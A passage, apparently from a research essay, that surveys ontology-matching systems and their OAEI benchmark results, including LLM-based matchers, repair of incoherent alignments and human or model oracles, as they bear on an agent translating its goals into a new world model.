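| Remove both lymphokine rules | Lymphokines are proteins of some kind | Every protein, to be sure of including them |

Removing the protein rule deletes less, but leaves out lymphokines that the body produces itself. Removing both lymphokine rules makes the duty far more expensive, but the agent can still fulfil it. LogMap would choose by comparing confidence values, which are not based on what anyone wants from lymphokines.

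The four correspondences about arms also have two smallest repairs, each of which deletes two of them. The first keeps the links from FMA's Arm to NCI's Arm and from FMA's Upper_Limb to NCI's Upper_Extremity. The second keeps the links from FMA's Arm to NCI's Upper_Extremity and from FMA's Upper_Limb to NCI's Arm. Both remove every conflict, but under the second the agent would still strap down the fingers. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues estimate the confidence of a correspondence by checking whether the classes around its two terms also match. They therefore choose the correct repair, which deletes correspondences with confidences of 0.06 and 0.30.

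Repairs of a large ontology alignment can differ greatly in size. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (2012) compared two repair programs on the same set of correspondences between FMA and SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary. LogMap removed 2,640 correspondences and Alcomo removed 829, yet both left every class able to have members. Solimando and colleagues, who repair violations of conservativity, accept even heavier losses. Their method removed up to 48% of the correspondences in the oil-industry case, because they preferred losing some good links to getting wrong answers from the database. This trade-off might suit an agent less well, because any link it deletes could be the only translation of some term in its goal.

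Two ontologies can conflict even when every correspondence between them is correct. The visceral pleura is a membrane around the lung. NCI locates it in a lung, but also has an axiom that places this kind of tissue only in the thoracic cavity. In FMA, a lung is a material thing, the thoracic cavity is an immaterial space, and nothing is both. Once the correspondences equate NCI's lung and thoracic cavity with FMA's, any visceral pleura would have to be located in something both material and immaterial, so none can exist. Deleting any of these correspondences would lose a good translation, so Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues ask an expert to change an axiom instead, such as NCI's restriction on where the tissue can be.

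Rovai's alternative to deletion is a program that searches over the direction of each correspondence. It starts with one-way inclusions, moves to a broader target class if an inclusion causes problems, and then adds the reverse inclusion wherever that causes none. For IES and HQDM, this produced 21 one-way statements that created no empty classes and no new relations among old terms. For example, every IES Entity is an HQDM "individual", but the reverse inclusion would have created 104 new relations in IES, including that every arrest is an Entity. An agent with a duty towards every Entity could use this link by extending the duty to every individual, but an agent that wanted to create an Entity could not rely on it, because the individual it created might be an arrest.

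Ontology alignments that pass these tests separately can still fail them when combined. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, linked IES to three ontologies of buildings and confirmed that each link was coherent and conservative. Merging all three left five classes unable to have members. One correspondence had equated two different meanings of "floor", and the mistake became detectable only with the axioms of a third ontology. Deleting that correspondence solved the problem. An agent that changes its world model repeatedly would therefore have to test each new link together with the links it already has.

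## How accurately programs match equivalent terms

Matching systems built on language models now correctly match many terms that have an exact equivalent. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one that runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Among terms with an equivalent in the other ontology, the system found the correct equivalent for 96% of body parts, 98% of drugs, 94% of diseases and 75% of foods.

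AgentMap converts each term's label and synonyms into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It retrieves the five target terms with the closest embeddings and asks a language model whether any of them is equivalent. If the model picks one, AgentMap prompts it to compare that term with its most similar parent and child in the hierarchy, in case one of these fits better. AgentMap also searches the 20 closest terms for identical labels or synonyms. If this search finds a different equivalent, AgentMap asks the model to choose between them.

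AgentMap's extra steps did little to improve the matching of equivalent terms. A single prompt with the same five candidates scored within four percentage points of AgentMap on all four pairs of ontologies. On the food pair, a single prompt with more candidates beat AgentMap, scoring 79%.

These percentages count only terms that have an equivalent, so proposing a match for a term that has none doesn't lower a system's score. That error matters to an agent, which doesn't know in advance whether its old terms have equivalents in its new ontology. For example, if an agent has a goal about witches and nothing in its new ontology corresponds to them, it needs a system that returns no match.

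In *OntoAligner-Ensemble*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues (2026) combined several matching systems by voting. Three used language models (Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), one compared the spelling of labels, and one used embeddings learned from the relations in each ontology. Across eight tasks, the combinations often did better than the single systems. Mixing all the methods generally raised precision, while combining only the language models more often gave a higher F1. Every language model in these two papers is small and cheap, so the best models of 2026 could probably do better.

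### How three systems find their matches

LogMap first indexes the labels and synonyms of both ontologies and uses the near-exact matches as anchors. It then explores the class hierarchies around each anchor and compares the labels there less strictly. For example, if "hand" matches in both ontologies, "finger bone" below one and "bone of finger" below the other become a likely pair. Finally, it repairs the result by deleting rules that leave classes empty.

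LogMap has several variants. LogMapLt does little more than compare labels. LogMap-Bio uses other biomedical ontologies as intermediaries, and LogMapLLM uses a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 in 2025) to judge LogMap's uncertain correspondences.

Matcha, which builds on an older system called AgreementMakerLight, compares labels in several ways and draws heavily on background knowledge. For example, a mouse's forelimb corresponds to a human's upper extremity, but the two labels share no words. Matcha can link them if a third ontology lists both phrases as names for the same thing. When it finds several correspondences for the same class, it keeps the one with the best score.

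*Agent-OM* (2023) describes two language-model agents with simple tools. The retrieval agent collects each term's name, a description of its meaning and its relations to other terms, and stores them with their embeddings. The matching agent finds the closest terms by each kind of information, merges the rankings and asks the language model whether the best candidates are equivalent. For the 2025 tests, the developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o models and kept only correspondences with a similarity of at least 0.9.

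How a program selects its final matches can affect accuracy more than how it weights the evidence for them. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) filters candidate matches by stable matching, which gives each class at most one partner and leaves no two classes that would both score better with each other than with the partners they have. On the anatomy test, removing this filter lowered F1 from 0.832 to 0.728. With the filter in place, changing the weight given to each kind of evidence moved F1 by less than 0.004.

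A one-to-one filter suits vocabularies that divide the world in the same way. Suppose the old ontology has a class of carbon atoms and the new one has only separate classes for carbon-12 and carbon-13. The filter would keep at most one of them as the match for carbon, so a goal about carbon would ignore the other isotope.

### What the campaign scores measure

The most detailed published results from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) are for its 2025 campaign. It planned to report the 2026 results at a workshop in late October. Organisers release the test cases in summer, and developers run their systems on them before submitting final versions in the autumn. Developers may tune a system on any test whose reference alignment is public, such as the anatomy test.

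The organisers usually run the submitted programs themselves. Agent-OM's developers instead sent in finished ontology alignments they had produced with a commercial language model. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) also accepts results "based on trust". Another worry is that a language model may have read a public reference alignment during training.

A good score on a public test may not carry over to a new pair of ontologies. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper on comparing formal versions of laws, cites a 2024 experiment in which Macilenti and colleagues took a prompting recipe from the OAEI tests and applied it to a larger, unpublished ontology alignment. The recipe lost most of its accuracy. They attributed the drop to the larger number of candidates and to broader and narrower terms, so it is not evidence that the model had memorised answers.

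Precision, recall and F1 treat all correct correspondences alike, including those that a program could find by comparing text. The anatomy test therefore adds recall+, which leaves out pairs whose labels are identical after normalising details such as capital letters. If *A* is the set of proposed correspondences, *R* the reference alignment and *T* the part of *R* with identical labels, then

$$\text{recall}^{+}=\frac{|A\cap(R\setminus T)|}{|R\setminus T|}$$

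The reference alignment for anatomy has 1,516 correspondences. Exact string matching proposes 946, of which about 943 are correct, so about 573 correct pairs have different labels. Matcha proposes 1,485 correspondences and gets about 1,412 right. It finds roughly 470 of those 573 pairs, a recall+ of 0.82.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report these scores for anatomy:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall+ |
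|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 |
| ALIN | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.912 | 0.700 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 |
| LogMap-Bio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.766 |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.602 |
| LogMapLt | 0.962 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.288 |
| DRAL-OA | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.560 |
| Exact string matching | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0.000 |

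String matching does so well partly because people had harmonised the two ontologies by hand. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) reports that this produced many trivial matches. Other pairs need careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge. An agent that learned its new ontology on its own would have no harmonised labels, so recall+ is a better guide than F1 to how well a matching system might work for it.

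LogMapLt and DRAL-OA have the same F1, but DRAL-OA finds almost twice as many of the difficult pairs. It also returns more wrong correspondences, about 260 compared with about 44 for LogMapLt.

LogMapLLM, which adds a language model to LogMap, made about 48 wrong proposals where LogMap made about 116, and only about ten fewer correct ones. The language model was therefore good at rejecting mistakes, but it did not help LogMap find pairs it had missed. LogMap-Bio found more of those pairs by using background ontologies, which raised recall+ from 0.602 to 0.766, but it took 29 minutes where LogMap took eight seconds.

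### Similar scores, different logical quality

The conference test uses seven ontologies about organising conferences, which form 21 pairs. Systems have to match properties as well as classes, but two of the seven participants, MDMapper and LSMatch, did not match properties. Scores are much lower than for anatomy. OAEI (2026) lists no separate conference test for its 2026 campaign.

The organisers also checked whether each ontology alignment was coherent, meaning that it left no class unable to have members, and counted conservativity violations, the new relations it implied among one ontology's own terms:

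| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Incoherent, out of 21 | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 7 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 8 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 3 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 3 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
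| Exact string matching | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 | – | – |

ALIN's F1 is 0.01 higher than LogMap's, yet a third of its ontology alignments are incoherent and none of LogMap's are. To see why F1 can't show this, let *c* be the number of correct correspondences, *p* the number proposed and *r* the number in the reference alignment. Precision is *c*/*p* and recall is *c*/*r*, so

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{p+r}$$

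This formula does not use the ontologies' axioms, so a wrong correspondence that empties a hundred classes, like the one Rovai found between two defence ontologies, lowers the score by the same amount as one that empties none. In anatomy, for example, Matcha had the highest F1, but only the LogMap family, except LogMapLt, produced coherent results.

LogMap's matches cause no logical contradictions because its repair step removes the ones that would. The step does not check for mergers of distinct terms, such as "arm" and "upper limb", so 21 conservativity violations remain.

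A program can also easily produce a coherent ontology alignment by proposing very few correspondences, since an alignment with none creates no conflicts. LSMatch has only two violations, but it misses more than half of the reference alignment. An agent that used it would keep its old distinctions but have no translation for many terms.

F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall. The organisers also report F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, and F2, which gives more to recall. LogMap and Matcha share the best F0.5, at 0.71, while ALIN has the best F2, at 0.67. Which system is best for an agent depends on whether a wrong translation would do more harm than a missing one.

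### Medical vocabularies and fan wikis

The Bio-ML test covers five pairs of large biomedical ontologies. Systems can enter with no examples of correct pairs, or with 30% of them for training and validation. These are the results without examples:

| Ontologies | Best system | Best F1 | LogMapLt | Agent-OM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIT and DOID, diseases | LogMap-Bio | 0.908 | 0.725 | 0.753 |
| OMIM and ORDO, diseases | LogMap-Bio | 0.715 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
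| SNOMED and FMA, body parts | BERTMap | 0.790 | 0.696 | – |
| SNOMED and NCIT, drugs | LogMapLLM | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.446 |
| SNOMED and NCIT, tumours | LogMapLLM | 0.782 | 0.670 | 0.211 |

Agent-OM came second on anatomy, but on three of its four tasks here it did worse than LogMapLt, which simply compares labels. Its similarity threshold may have suited anatomy better than these ontologies. A matching system's success on one pair of ontologies is weak evidence of how it will do on another, even within medicine.

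Examples of correct pairs can help a lot. BioGITOM combines embeddings of definitions with a neural network that reads the structure of the ontologies. Its score on NCIT and DOID rose from 0.755 to 0.918 when it had 30% of the reference alignment as examples. But that 30% is about 1,400 pairs, which is a lot for the people who oversee an agent to provide.

Bio-ML also tests how high each system ranks the correct term in a shortlist of similar ones. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct term's rank, so it is 1 if the correct term always comes first. BERTMap, which trains a small language model to recognise synonyms, scored 0.954 on the tumour vocabularies, though its F1 there was 0.643. Picking the best match from a list that contains it is evidently much easier than finding candidates among thousands of terms and rejecting those that don't match. Song and colleagues' percentages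 are high partly for the same reason, since every term included in them has a match.

For three of the five pairs, the reference alignment comes from the UMLS Metathesaurus, which is also the source of the conflict over lymphokines. A system that deletes such a link to restore coherence loses some recall. This may be one reason LogMap scored 0.651 on body parts, while LogMapLt, which compares labels and skips the repair, scored 0.696.

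In the knowledge graph test, systems match individual characters and places, as well as classes and properties, using data from fan wikis about Star Wars, Star Trek and Marvel. Most of the reference alignment comes from links between the wikis' pages. The best system overall, DogMa, reached an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a simple program that compares labels and alternative labels. Another newcomer, TIM, reached 0.95 on classes and 0.97 on properties, compared with 0.71 and 0.76 for the simple program. LogMap and Matcha returned no property matches, possibly because of how the files declare properties, so with either system a goal about who is whose sibling would have lost its main relation.

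Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues nevertheless see a "performance plateau" in the tests that match classes and properties without individuals. Most long-standing participants' scores on anatomy changed little between 2024 and 2025, and Matcha's did not change, although ALIN's rose from 0.851 to 0.912. The organisers add that established developers now spend more effort on new tests than on old ones, which may partly explain the plateau. The gains on the knowledge graph test also suggest newer methods still have room to improve. For the conference ontologies, though, part of the remaining gap may come from the reference alignment itself.

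### When people disagree about the match

The conference test has a second kind of reference alignment, based on crowdsourced judgements. Each correspondence's score is the share of people in the group who agreed with it. In one evaluation, a correspondence counts as correct if at least half of them agreed. In another, the organisers use the shares as weights, so a correspondence that 60% of people accept counts for less than one that everybody accepts.

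Weighting by agreement almost removes the differences between systems:

| System | F1, curated reference | F1, weighted by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Matcha | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Agent-OM | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| MDMapper | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LogMapLt | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| LSMatch | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The curated reference here is the original version of the conference reference, so the scores against it differ slightly from those above. LSMatch moves from last place to just ahead of LogMap because many of the correspondences it had missed were ones people disagreed about, and missing those now lowers its score less.

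The other evaluation, which uses a cut-off at half, gives a rough idea of how common disagreement is. LSMatch's precision stays at 0.88 and its recall rises from 0.42 to 0.53. If it proposed the same correspondences both times, the reference alignment must have shrunk by about a fifth, which means most of the group rejected about one in five of the correspondences the curators had accepted.

Specialists disagree too. In *Jackalope Plus Adventures*, Kaduk, Talapova and colleagues asked three experts to map 749 medical terms to standard concepts, then compared the results with a reference curated by a professional community. The experts matched the reference exactly for 68%, 63% and 54% of the terms. They sometimes split a compound term differently or chose a neighbouring concept, and Kaduk and colleagues note that a strict comparison may count valid alternatives as errors. An automated tool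 that had not been tuned for the task matched the reference exactly for only 13% of the terms, but shared at least one concept with it for another 63%. The tool took 16 minutes, while the experts took 7 to 16 hours.

Some newer tests start without a human-made reference. For a set of defence ontologies that joined the 2026 campaign, *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) builds a consensus from the votes of existing matching systems, which it groups into families. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but a high score shows only that a program agrees with other programs, and they may all rely on the same misleading labels. The paper describes plans to improve the consensus with domain experts.

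Most of the curated conference correspondences still had majority support, and the three medical experts agreed with the reference more often than not, so translation isn't arbitrary. But for a sizeable minority of terms, there may be no single translation that every competent person would accept. An agent would benefit from knowing which terms these are, but most matching systems can't identify them. Five of the seven systems in the conference evaluation gave every correspondence they proposed a confidence of 1.

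Even a reliable record of how many people consider two terms equivalent would not determine what a particular goal means. Suppose an agent has to send a badge to every participant in a conference, and its new ontology has a class of attendees. Six people in ten consider the two terms equivalent, while the other four think that remote speakers participate without attending. The agent could follow the majority and send badges only to attendees, or it could assign 0.4 of the usual utility to sending a remote speaker a badge. Both choices undervalue remote speakers' badges if the designer who wrote the goal agrees with the minority.

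## Where matching systems fail

Matching systems score best when every term has a readable English label and an exact equivalent in the other ontology. An agent's new world model may have neither. Its classes may be broader or narrower than the old ones, it may express an old concept only by combining several terms, or its parts may have no names. OAEI has tests for each of these changes, and systems scored much lower on them in the 2025 campaign. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) includes the tests again.

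### Broader, narrower and overlapping classes

An old term with no equivalent in the new ontology may still fall under a broader class there. To test whether programs can find that class, Song and colleagues deleted the equivalents of some terms from the target ontology and moved the deleted classes' subclasses up a level. The correct answer for each of these terms was then the class directly above its deleted equivalent. Nothing in the input showed which terms had lost their equivalents.

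If AgentMap's language model finds no equivalent among the five closest terms, AgentMap asks it whether any of the five is broader than the old term. If none is, AgentMap tries their parents and then their grandparents. It found at least 75% of the equivalents on every pair of ontologies, but far fewer of the broader classes:

| Ontologies | AgentMap | One prompt, five closest terms | One prompt, more terms and step-by-step reasoning |
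|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Drugs | 38% | 3% | 29% |
| Diseases | 51% | 36% | 48% |
| Foods | 17% | 9% | 16% |

AgentMap's extra steps did little to help find equivalents, but they did help find broader classes. A broader class often has a different label, so it may not be among the five closest terms. When Song and colleagues added those terms' parents, grandparents and children to the prompt, the score for drugs rose from 3% to 18%, even without step-by-step reasoning.

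The test accepts only the nearest broader class. If a program chooses the class one level higher, the answer counts as wrong even though the inclusion is true. The scores therefore understate how many usable inclusions AgentMap finds.

OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025) describes a new test in the 2025 campaign that requires programs to state whether two classes are equivalent, one is broader or narrower than the other, they overlap, or they have no members in common. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that LogMap-Bio had the best average F1 over ten pairs of vocabularies, at 19%. On the five pairs of industrial product classifications, MDMapper had the best average, at 9%. *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025* (Liu, Hansen and Grode, 2025) describes MDMapper as a system for product data that also handles relations other than equivalence, so its low score was not due to being unsuited to the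 task.

MDMapper's 9% comes almost entirely from one pair of classifications, ETIM and eClass:

| Classifications | Equivalent | Broader or narrower | Overlapping | MDMapper's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 44.1% |
| eClass and GPC | 251 | 1,630 | 11,014 | 0.4% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 255 | 1,627 | 17,738 | 0.6% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 0.2% |

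A program that found all 329 equivalences between eClass and UNSPSC and nothing else would have an F1 of about 1%. For ETIM and eClass, the same strategy would score 78%. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how few equivalences there are to find. But MDMapper was also often wrong, as only 12% of its proposals for eClass and UNSPSC were correct.

Failing to find overlaps probably matters less to an agent than these scores suggest. If the agent learns that two product classes overlap, it still doesn't know which products belong to both, so it can't use the overlap to translate a goal. Knowing that one class is broader or narrower than another is more useful, but the programs have trouble finding those relations too. One pair of vocabularies in the test has no overlaps, and 692 of its 762 relations are broader or narrower. The best F1 on that pair was 13%.

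### Partial credit for near misses

An exact score gives no credit for a class that is only slightly too narrow. The campaign's isAmong score does, by comparing sets of descendant classes. For a class *c*, let *P*(*c*) be the set of classes that the program's match covers, and *R*(*c*) the set that the reference alignment covers. Then

$$\text{precision}^{*}=\frac{|P(c)\cap R(c)|}{|P(c)|},\qquad \text{recall}^{*}=\frac{|P(c)\cap R(c)|}{|R(c)|}$$

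and the organisers average the results over the classes of both ontologies.

Suppose the reference alignment places an old class under "drinks", which covers ten classes, but a program places it under "plant-based drinks", which covers four of those ten. Precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. An exact-match score would be 0.

Partial credit raises MDMapper's score on GPC and UNSPSC from 0.6% to 9%, so some of its errors there were near misses. LogMap now has the best average over all ten pairs, but that average is only 20%, so the programs still miss most of what the reference alignments contain.

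### Concepts that need several terms

In the example of accepted papers, one ontology has a class for them and the other has to combine three terms:

$$\mathrm{AcceptedPaper}\equiv\mathrm{Paper}\sqcap\exists\,\mathrm{hasDecision}.\mathrm{Acceptance}$$

The right side means "a paper with at least one decision that is an acceptance". A program that compares single terms can't find this correspondence.

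Searching for combinations takes a lot of computation. If the second ontology has 60 classes and 40 relations, there are 60 possible matches with a single class, but 60 × 40 × 60 = 144,000 expressions of the form above. *Results of CMatch in OAEI 2025* (Sousa, Lima and Trojahn, 2025) names two main difficulties: the large number of candidates and writing the correspondence as a correct logical expression.

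OAEI tests this on three of the conference ontologies. According to OAEI's *Complex track* (2026), three experts wrote the reference alignment, which has 79 composite correspondences, and four experts checked it. Matcha was the only entrant in 2025, and none of its composite correspondences was correct. All of them were intersections. Some intersected a class with a relation, as in "paper and has-decision", which makes no sense because papers are single things and a relation holds between pairs of things. Matcha should have restricted the class to papers that have a certain kind of decision. Its intersections of two classes were well formed but also wrong.

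On the other composite tests, the organisers measure how close a proposal comes to the reference. Graph edit distance turns each correspondence into a graph and counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Tree edit distance does something similar with trees, after pairing each proposed correspondence with the most similar one in the reference. The organisers convert the distances into F1 scores:

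| Ontologies | System | F1 by graph | F1 by tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference and Ekaw | Matcha | 0.591 | 0.000 |
| Conference and Ekaw, with individuals added | CANARD (2020) | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| GeoLink Base and Modular | AROA (2020) | 0.482 | 0.388 |
| GeoLink Base and Modular | Matcha | 0.355 | 0.002 |
| GeoLink Base and Modular | CMatch | 0.276 | 0.104 |

Matcha's two scores differ so much partly because the graph measure includes one-to-one matches. OAEI (2025) suggests that Matcha did well on that measure because it produced more of these matches than other systems. It also notes that Matcha's output was not in the expected format, which may have lowered its tree scores. On GeoLink, a system from 2020 still leads on both measures.

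A high edit score shows that two expressions are similar in form, but their meanings may differ. Equating "accepted paper" with "paper" takes only a few edits to correct, but the match wrongly includes every rejected paper.

The organisers therefore also check which classes each proposal uses. In one biomedical test, programs must define terms such as "decreased circulating cortisol level" by combining terms from other ontologies, including ones for chemicals and anatomy. Matcha, the only entrant, had a graph score of 0.465 on the human terms. But only 14% of its 5,987 definitions used exactly the right classes, and 38% used none of the right ones.

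### Things without names

The pharmacogenomics test most resembles the task of matching a learned world model, because its items have no labels. Each item records that patients who take certain drugs and have certain genetic factors may experience a certain effect. For example, codeine does not have its expected effect in people with a particular version of the gene CYP2D6. The web's ontology languages can only relate two things at a time, so each record becomes a nameless individual with links to its drugs, genes and effects. A program can identify the record only by following those links.

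The full test has 50,435 records, which the organisers split evenly between two ontologies. Systems must find records that are identical, equivalent, more specific, more general or loosely related. No developer entered a system in 2025, so the organisers ran systems from other tests, and none of them matched any records.

LogMap failed because the records had no labels. When the organisers added labels, every version of LogMap found matches. The organisers then changed the links around the labelled records, and LogMap's matches stayed the same. OAEI (2025) concludes that LogMap uses only the labels here. If an agent used LogMap to match unnamed parts of two world models, any names the agent invented for those parts would determine the matches.

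Matcha ran out of memory on the full tests, but it matched pairs of unlabelled records in small trials. Each record had links to and from its components, and Matcha used these links erratically. Removing the link in one direction stopped it from finding a match, but removing the links in both directions did not. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues still consider Matcha the most promising of the systems they tried, and they cite methods built specially for such records. The failures therefore show the limits of general-purpose matching systems, not that the task is impossible.

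### Misleading labels and other languages

Labels can also lead a program to match unrelated concepts. When Rovai linked the defence ontology IES to other ontologies, a reviewer rejected seven of the program's proposed matches, five of which paired different concepts that shared a name. One equated an IES "State", which is a temporal part of something, with a device's "State" of being on or off.

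Confidence values don't always reveal such mistakes. In a 2025 test on ontologies of the circular economy, every match that Matcha gave its highest confidence was wrong. Discarding matches with confidence below 0.9 raised its precision from 0.149 to 0.459 without losing any correct ones, but those high-confidence errors remained.

OAEI's MultiFarm test changes the labels and keeps the concepts. It translates the conference ontologies into 12 languages and asks programs to match, for example, one ontology in Czech with another in Arabic. The organisers score 24 tasks for each of 55 language pairs:

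| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Matcha | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| LogMap | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| LogMapLt | 0.84 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

OAEI (2025) also gives a macro-averaged F1 of 0.37 for the best system. LogMap found more than half of the reference alignment on the English versions, but a tenth in this test. The classes and the relations between them had not changed, so LogMap must have relied mostly on the words to find matches in English.

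A smaller test on archaeological vocabularies had similar results. Averaged over all systems, F1 was 0.47 between two German vocabularies but 0.04 between a French and an Italian one. Agent-OM, which uses language models, was the only system to find any correct French–Italian matches. Better language models should therefore help an agent whose new ontology has labels in another language, but they may help less if the new ontology has no labels.

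### Correction by people

A person could check a matching system's proposals before the agent relies on them. OAEI simulates this with a program that answers questions from the reference alignment and gives a wrong answer at random at a set rate. A system may ask about up to three linked correspondences at once. Two systems took part in 2025, with these F1 scores:

| User | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy |
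|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| No wrong answers | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| 10% wrong | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| 20% wrong | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| 30% wrong | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

A perfect user helps ALIN much more than LogMap on the conference ontologies, but a user who is wrong 30% of the time does ALIN far more harm. This is partly because ALIN has a perfect user check 554 correspondences there, compared with 246 for LogMap. Also, when a user accepts a match between two classes, ALIN considers new matches between their subclasses and properties, so one wrong "yes" can lead to more wrong candidates. LogMap uses the answers only to filter candidates it already has. On the anatomy ontologies, LogMap has the user check more correspondences than ALIN does but still loses less from wrong answers, which suggests that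 how a system uses the answers matters more than how many it requests.

A user's wrong answers are especially harmful when most of the proposed correspondences are wrong. Based on the published figures, about 12 in every 100 correspondences that ALIN asks about in the conference test are correct. A user who errs 30% of the time would accept about 8 of those 12 but also about 26 of the 88 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of the accepted correspondences would be mistakes.

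The agent could ask several people. If three users each err independently 30% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 22% of the time. But some pairs of terms are more confusing than others, so real experts probably make many of the same mistakes, and a majority vote wouldn't correct those.

Users who can only accept or reject proposals also can't supply a missing match. When Rovai linked IES to standard ontologies for geographic data, data catalogues and time, the program proposed no matches. A reviewer had to search the ontologies to find where they connected.

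### Language models in the expert's place

ALIN already submits its uncertain matches to ChatGPT when there is no user. In *ALIN Results for OAEI 2025*, da Silva, Revoredo and colleagues (2025) report that this raised recall on the conference ontologies from 0.44 to 0.68 but lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.62, compared with the 2024 version, which kept only the matches it accepted automatically. ALIN's scores with ChatGPT fell between its scores with simulated users who gave 0% and 10% wrong answers on anatomy, and between those with 10% and 20% on the conference ontologies.

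Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, tested this approach with LogMap on nine biomedical tasks. For each pair LogMap classed as uncertain, they gave a language model the two names and a broader class for each, and asked whether the two meant the same thing. They compared five models and six prompt styles. The best combination was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain-language prompt that included synonyms.

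On average, that model accepted 82% of the correct pairs and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. On the same pairs, LogMap automatically accepted 85% of the correct ones but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones. The model's effect on the final alignments was similar to that of a simulated user who is wrong 20% of the time.

This raised LogMap's average F1 only from 0.737 to 0.749, partly because the model can't restore matches that LogMap missed. The model also did badly on one task, matching FMA with SNOMED, where it accepted only 48% of the correct pairs and F1 fell from 0.710 to 0.694.

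The models made different kinds of mistakes on the anatomy test:

| Model | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 26% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8b | 76% | 18% |

An agent that could do serious harm with a wrong translation might be better off with the small open model Qwen3-8b, even though that model rejects many correct pairs. These models are all small and date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 suggests that newer ones will do better.

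Checks of this kind cost only one to four cents per thousand questions with the Google and OpenAI models. But asking the same model again may not help much. In four repeated runs with two of the Gemini models, accuracy scores barely changed, which suggests most of the mistakes were systematic.

Lushnei and colleagues also checked whether a model had memorised the reference alignment for one pair of disease ontologies. When they gave it only the terms' web identifiers, without names, it did no better than chance, so it is unlikely to have memorised the published list of identifiers. It could still have seen the same matches by name, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out earlier exposure to the tests.

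### Matches that language models make up

*OAEI-LLM* (2024) proposed adding a record of language models' hallucinations to OAEI's tests. Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *OAEI-LLM-T*, built such a record by running Agent-OM with ten language models on seven of the tests. They sorted the differences between the models' matches and the reference alignments into six kinds. Suppose the correct match for "Chair" is "Chairman":

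| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing from the model's matches | The model finds no match for "Chair" |
| Missing from the reference | The model matches two terms that the reference leaves unmatched |
| Too broad | "Conference role" |
| Too narrow | "Session chair" |
| False | "Conference furniture" |
| Disputed | "Conference chair" |

On the anatomy test, the GPT, Claude and Qwen models more often left out matches that were in the reference, while Gemma and ChatGLM more often added matches that were not. Llama 3 tended to leave matches out but Llama 3.1 tended to add them, so an agent that switched to a newer version of the same model could start making a different kind of error.

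When a model matched a term to the wrong partner, most of its choices were disputed or too narrow, and a few were too broad. Very rarely was a choice simply false, as in the furniture example. This is reassuring about the models' grasp of the subject, but it makes the errors harder to catch. A reviewer would notice at once that a chairman is not furniture, but could easily approve "session chair" and leave the person who chairs the whole conference out of a goal.

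Some of these differences are only loosely "hallucinations". A missing match is an omission, and Qiang and colleagues accept that a disputed match may be defensible because reference alignments contain mistakes. The proportions are also uncertain because GPT-4o, one of the ten models tested, classified the incorrect matches. It saw only the two labels and the name of the subject, not the ontologies' definitions.

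## Concepts that separately learned models share

A world model learned from data may have no labels for a program like LogMap to compare, because its concepts are patterns of numbers inside a network. An agent can then match these concepts with an older model's only by comparing how the two models handle the same observations. This can work only if separately learned models have similar concepts.

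### Natural latents

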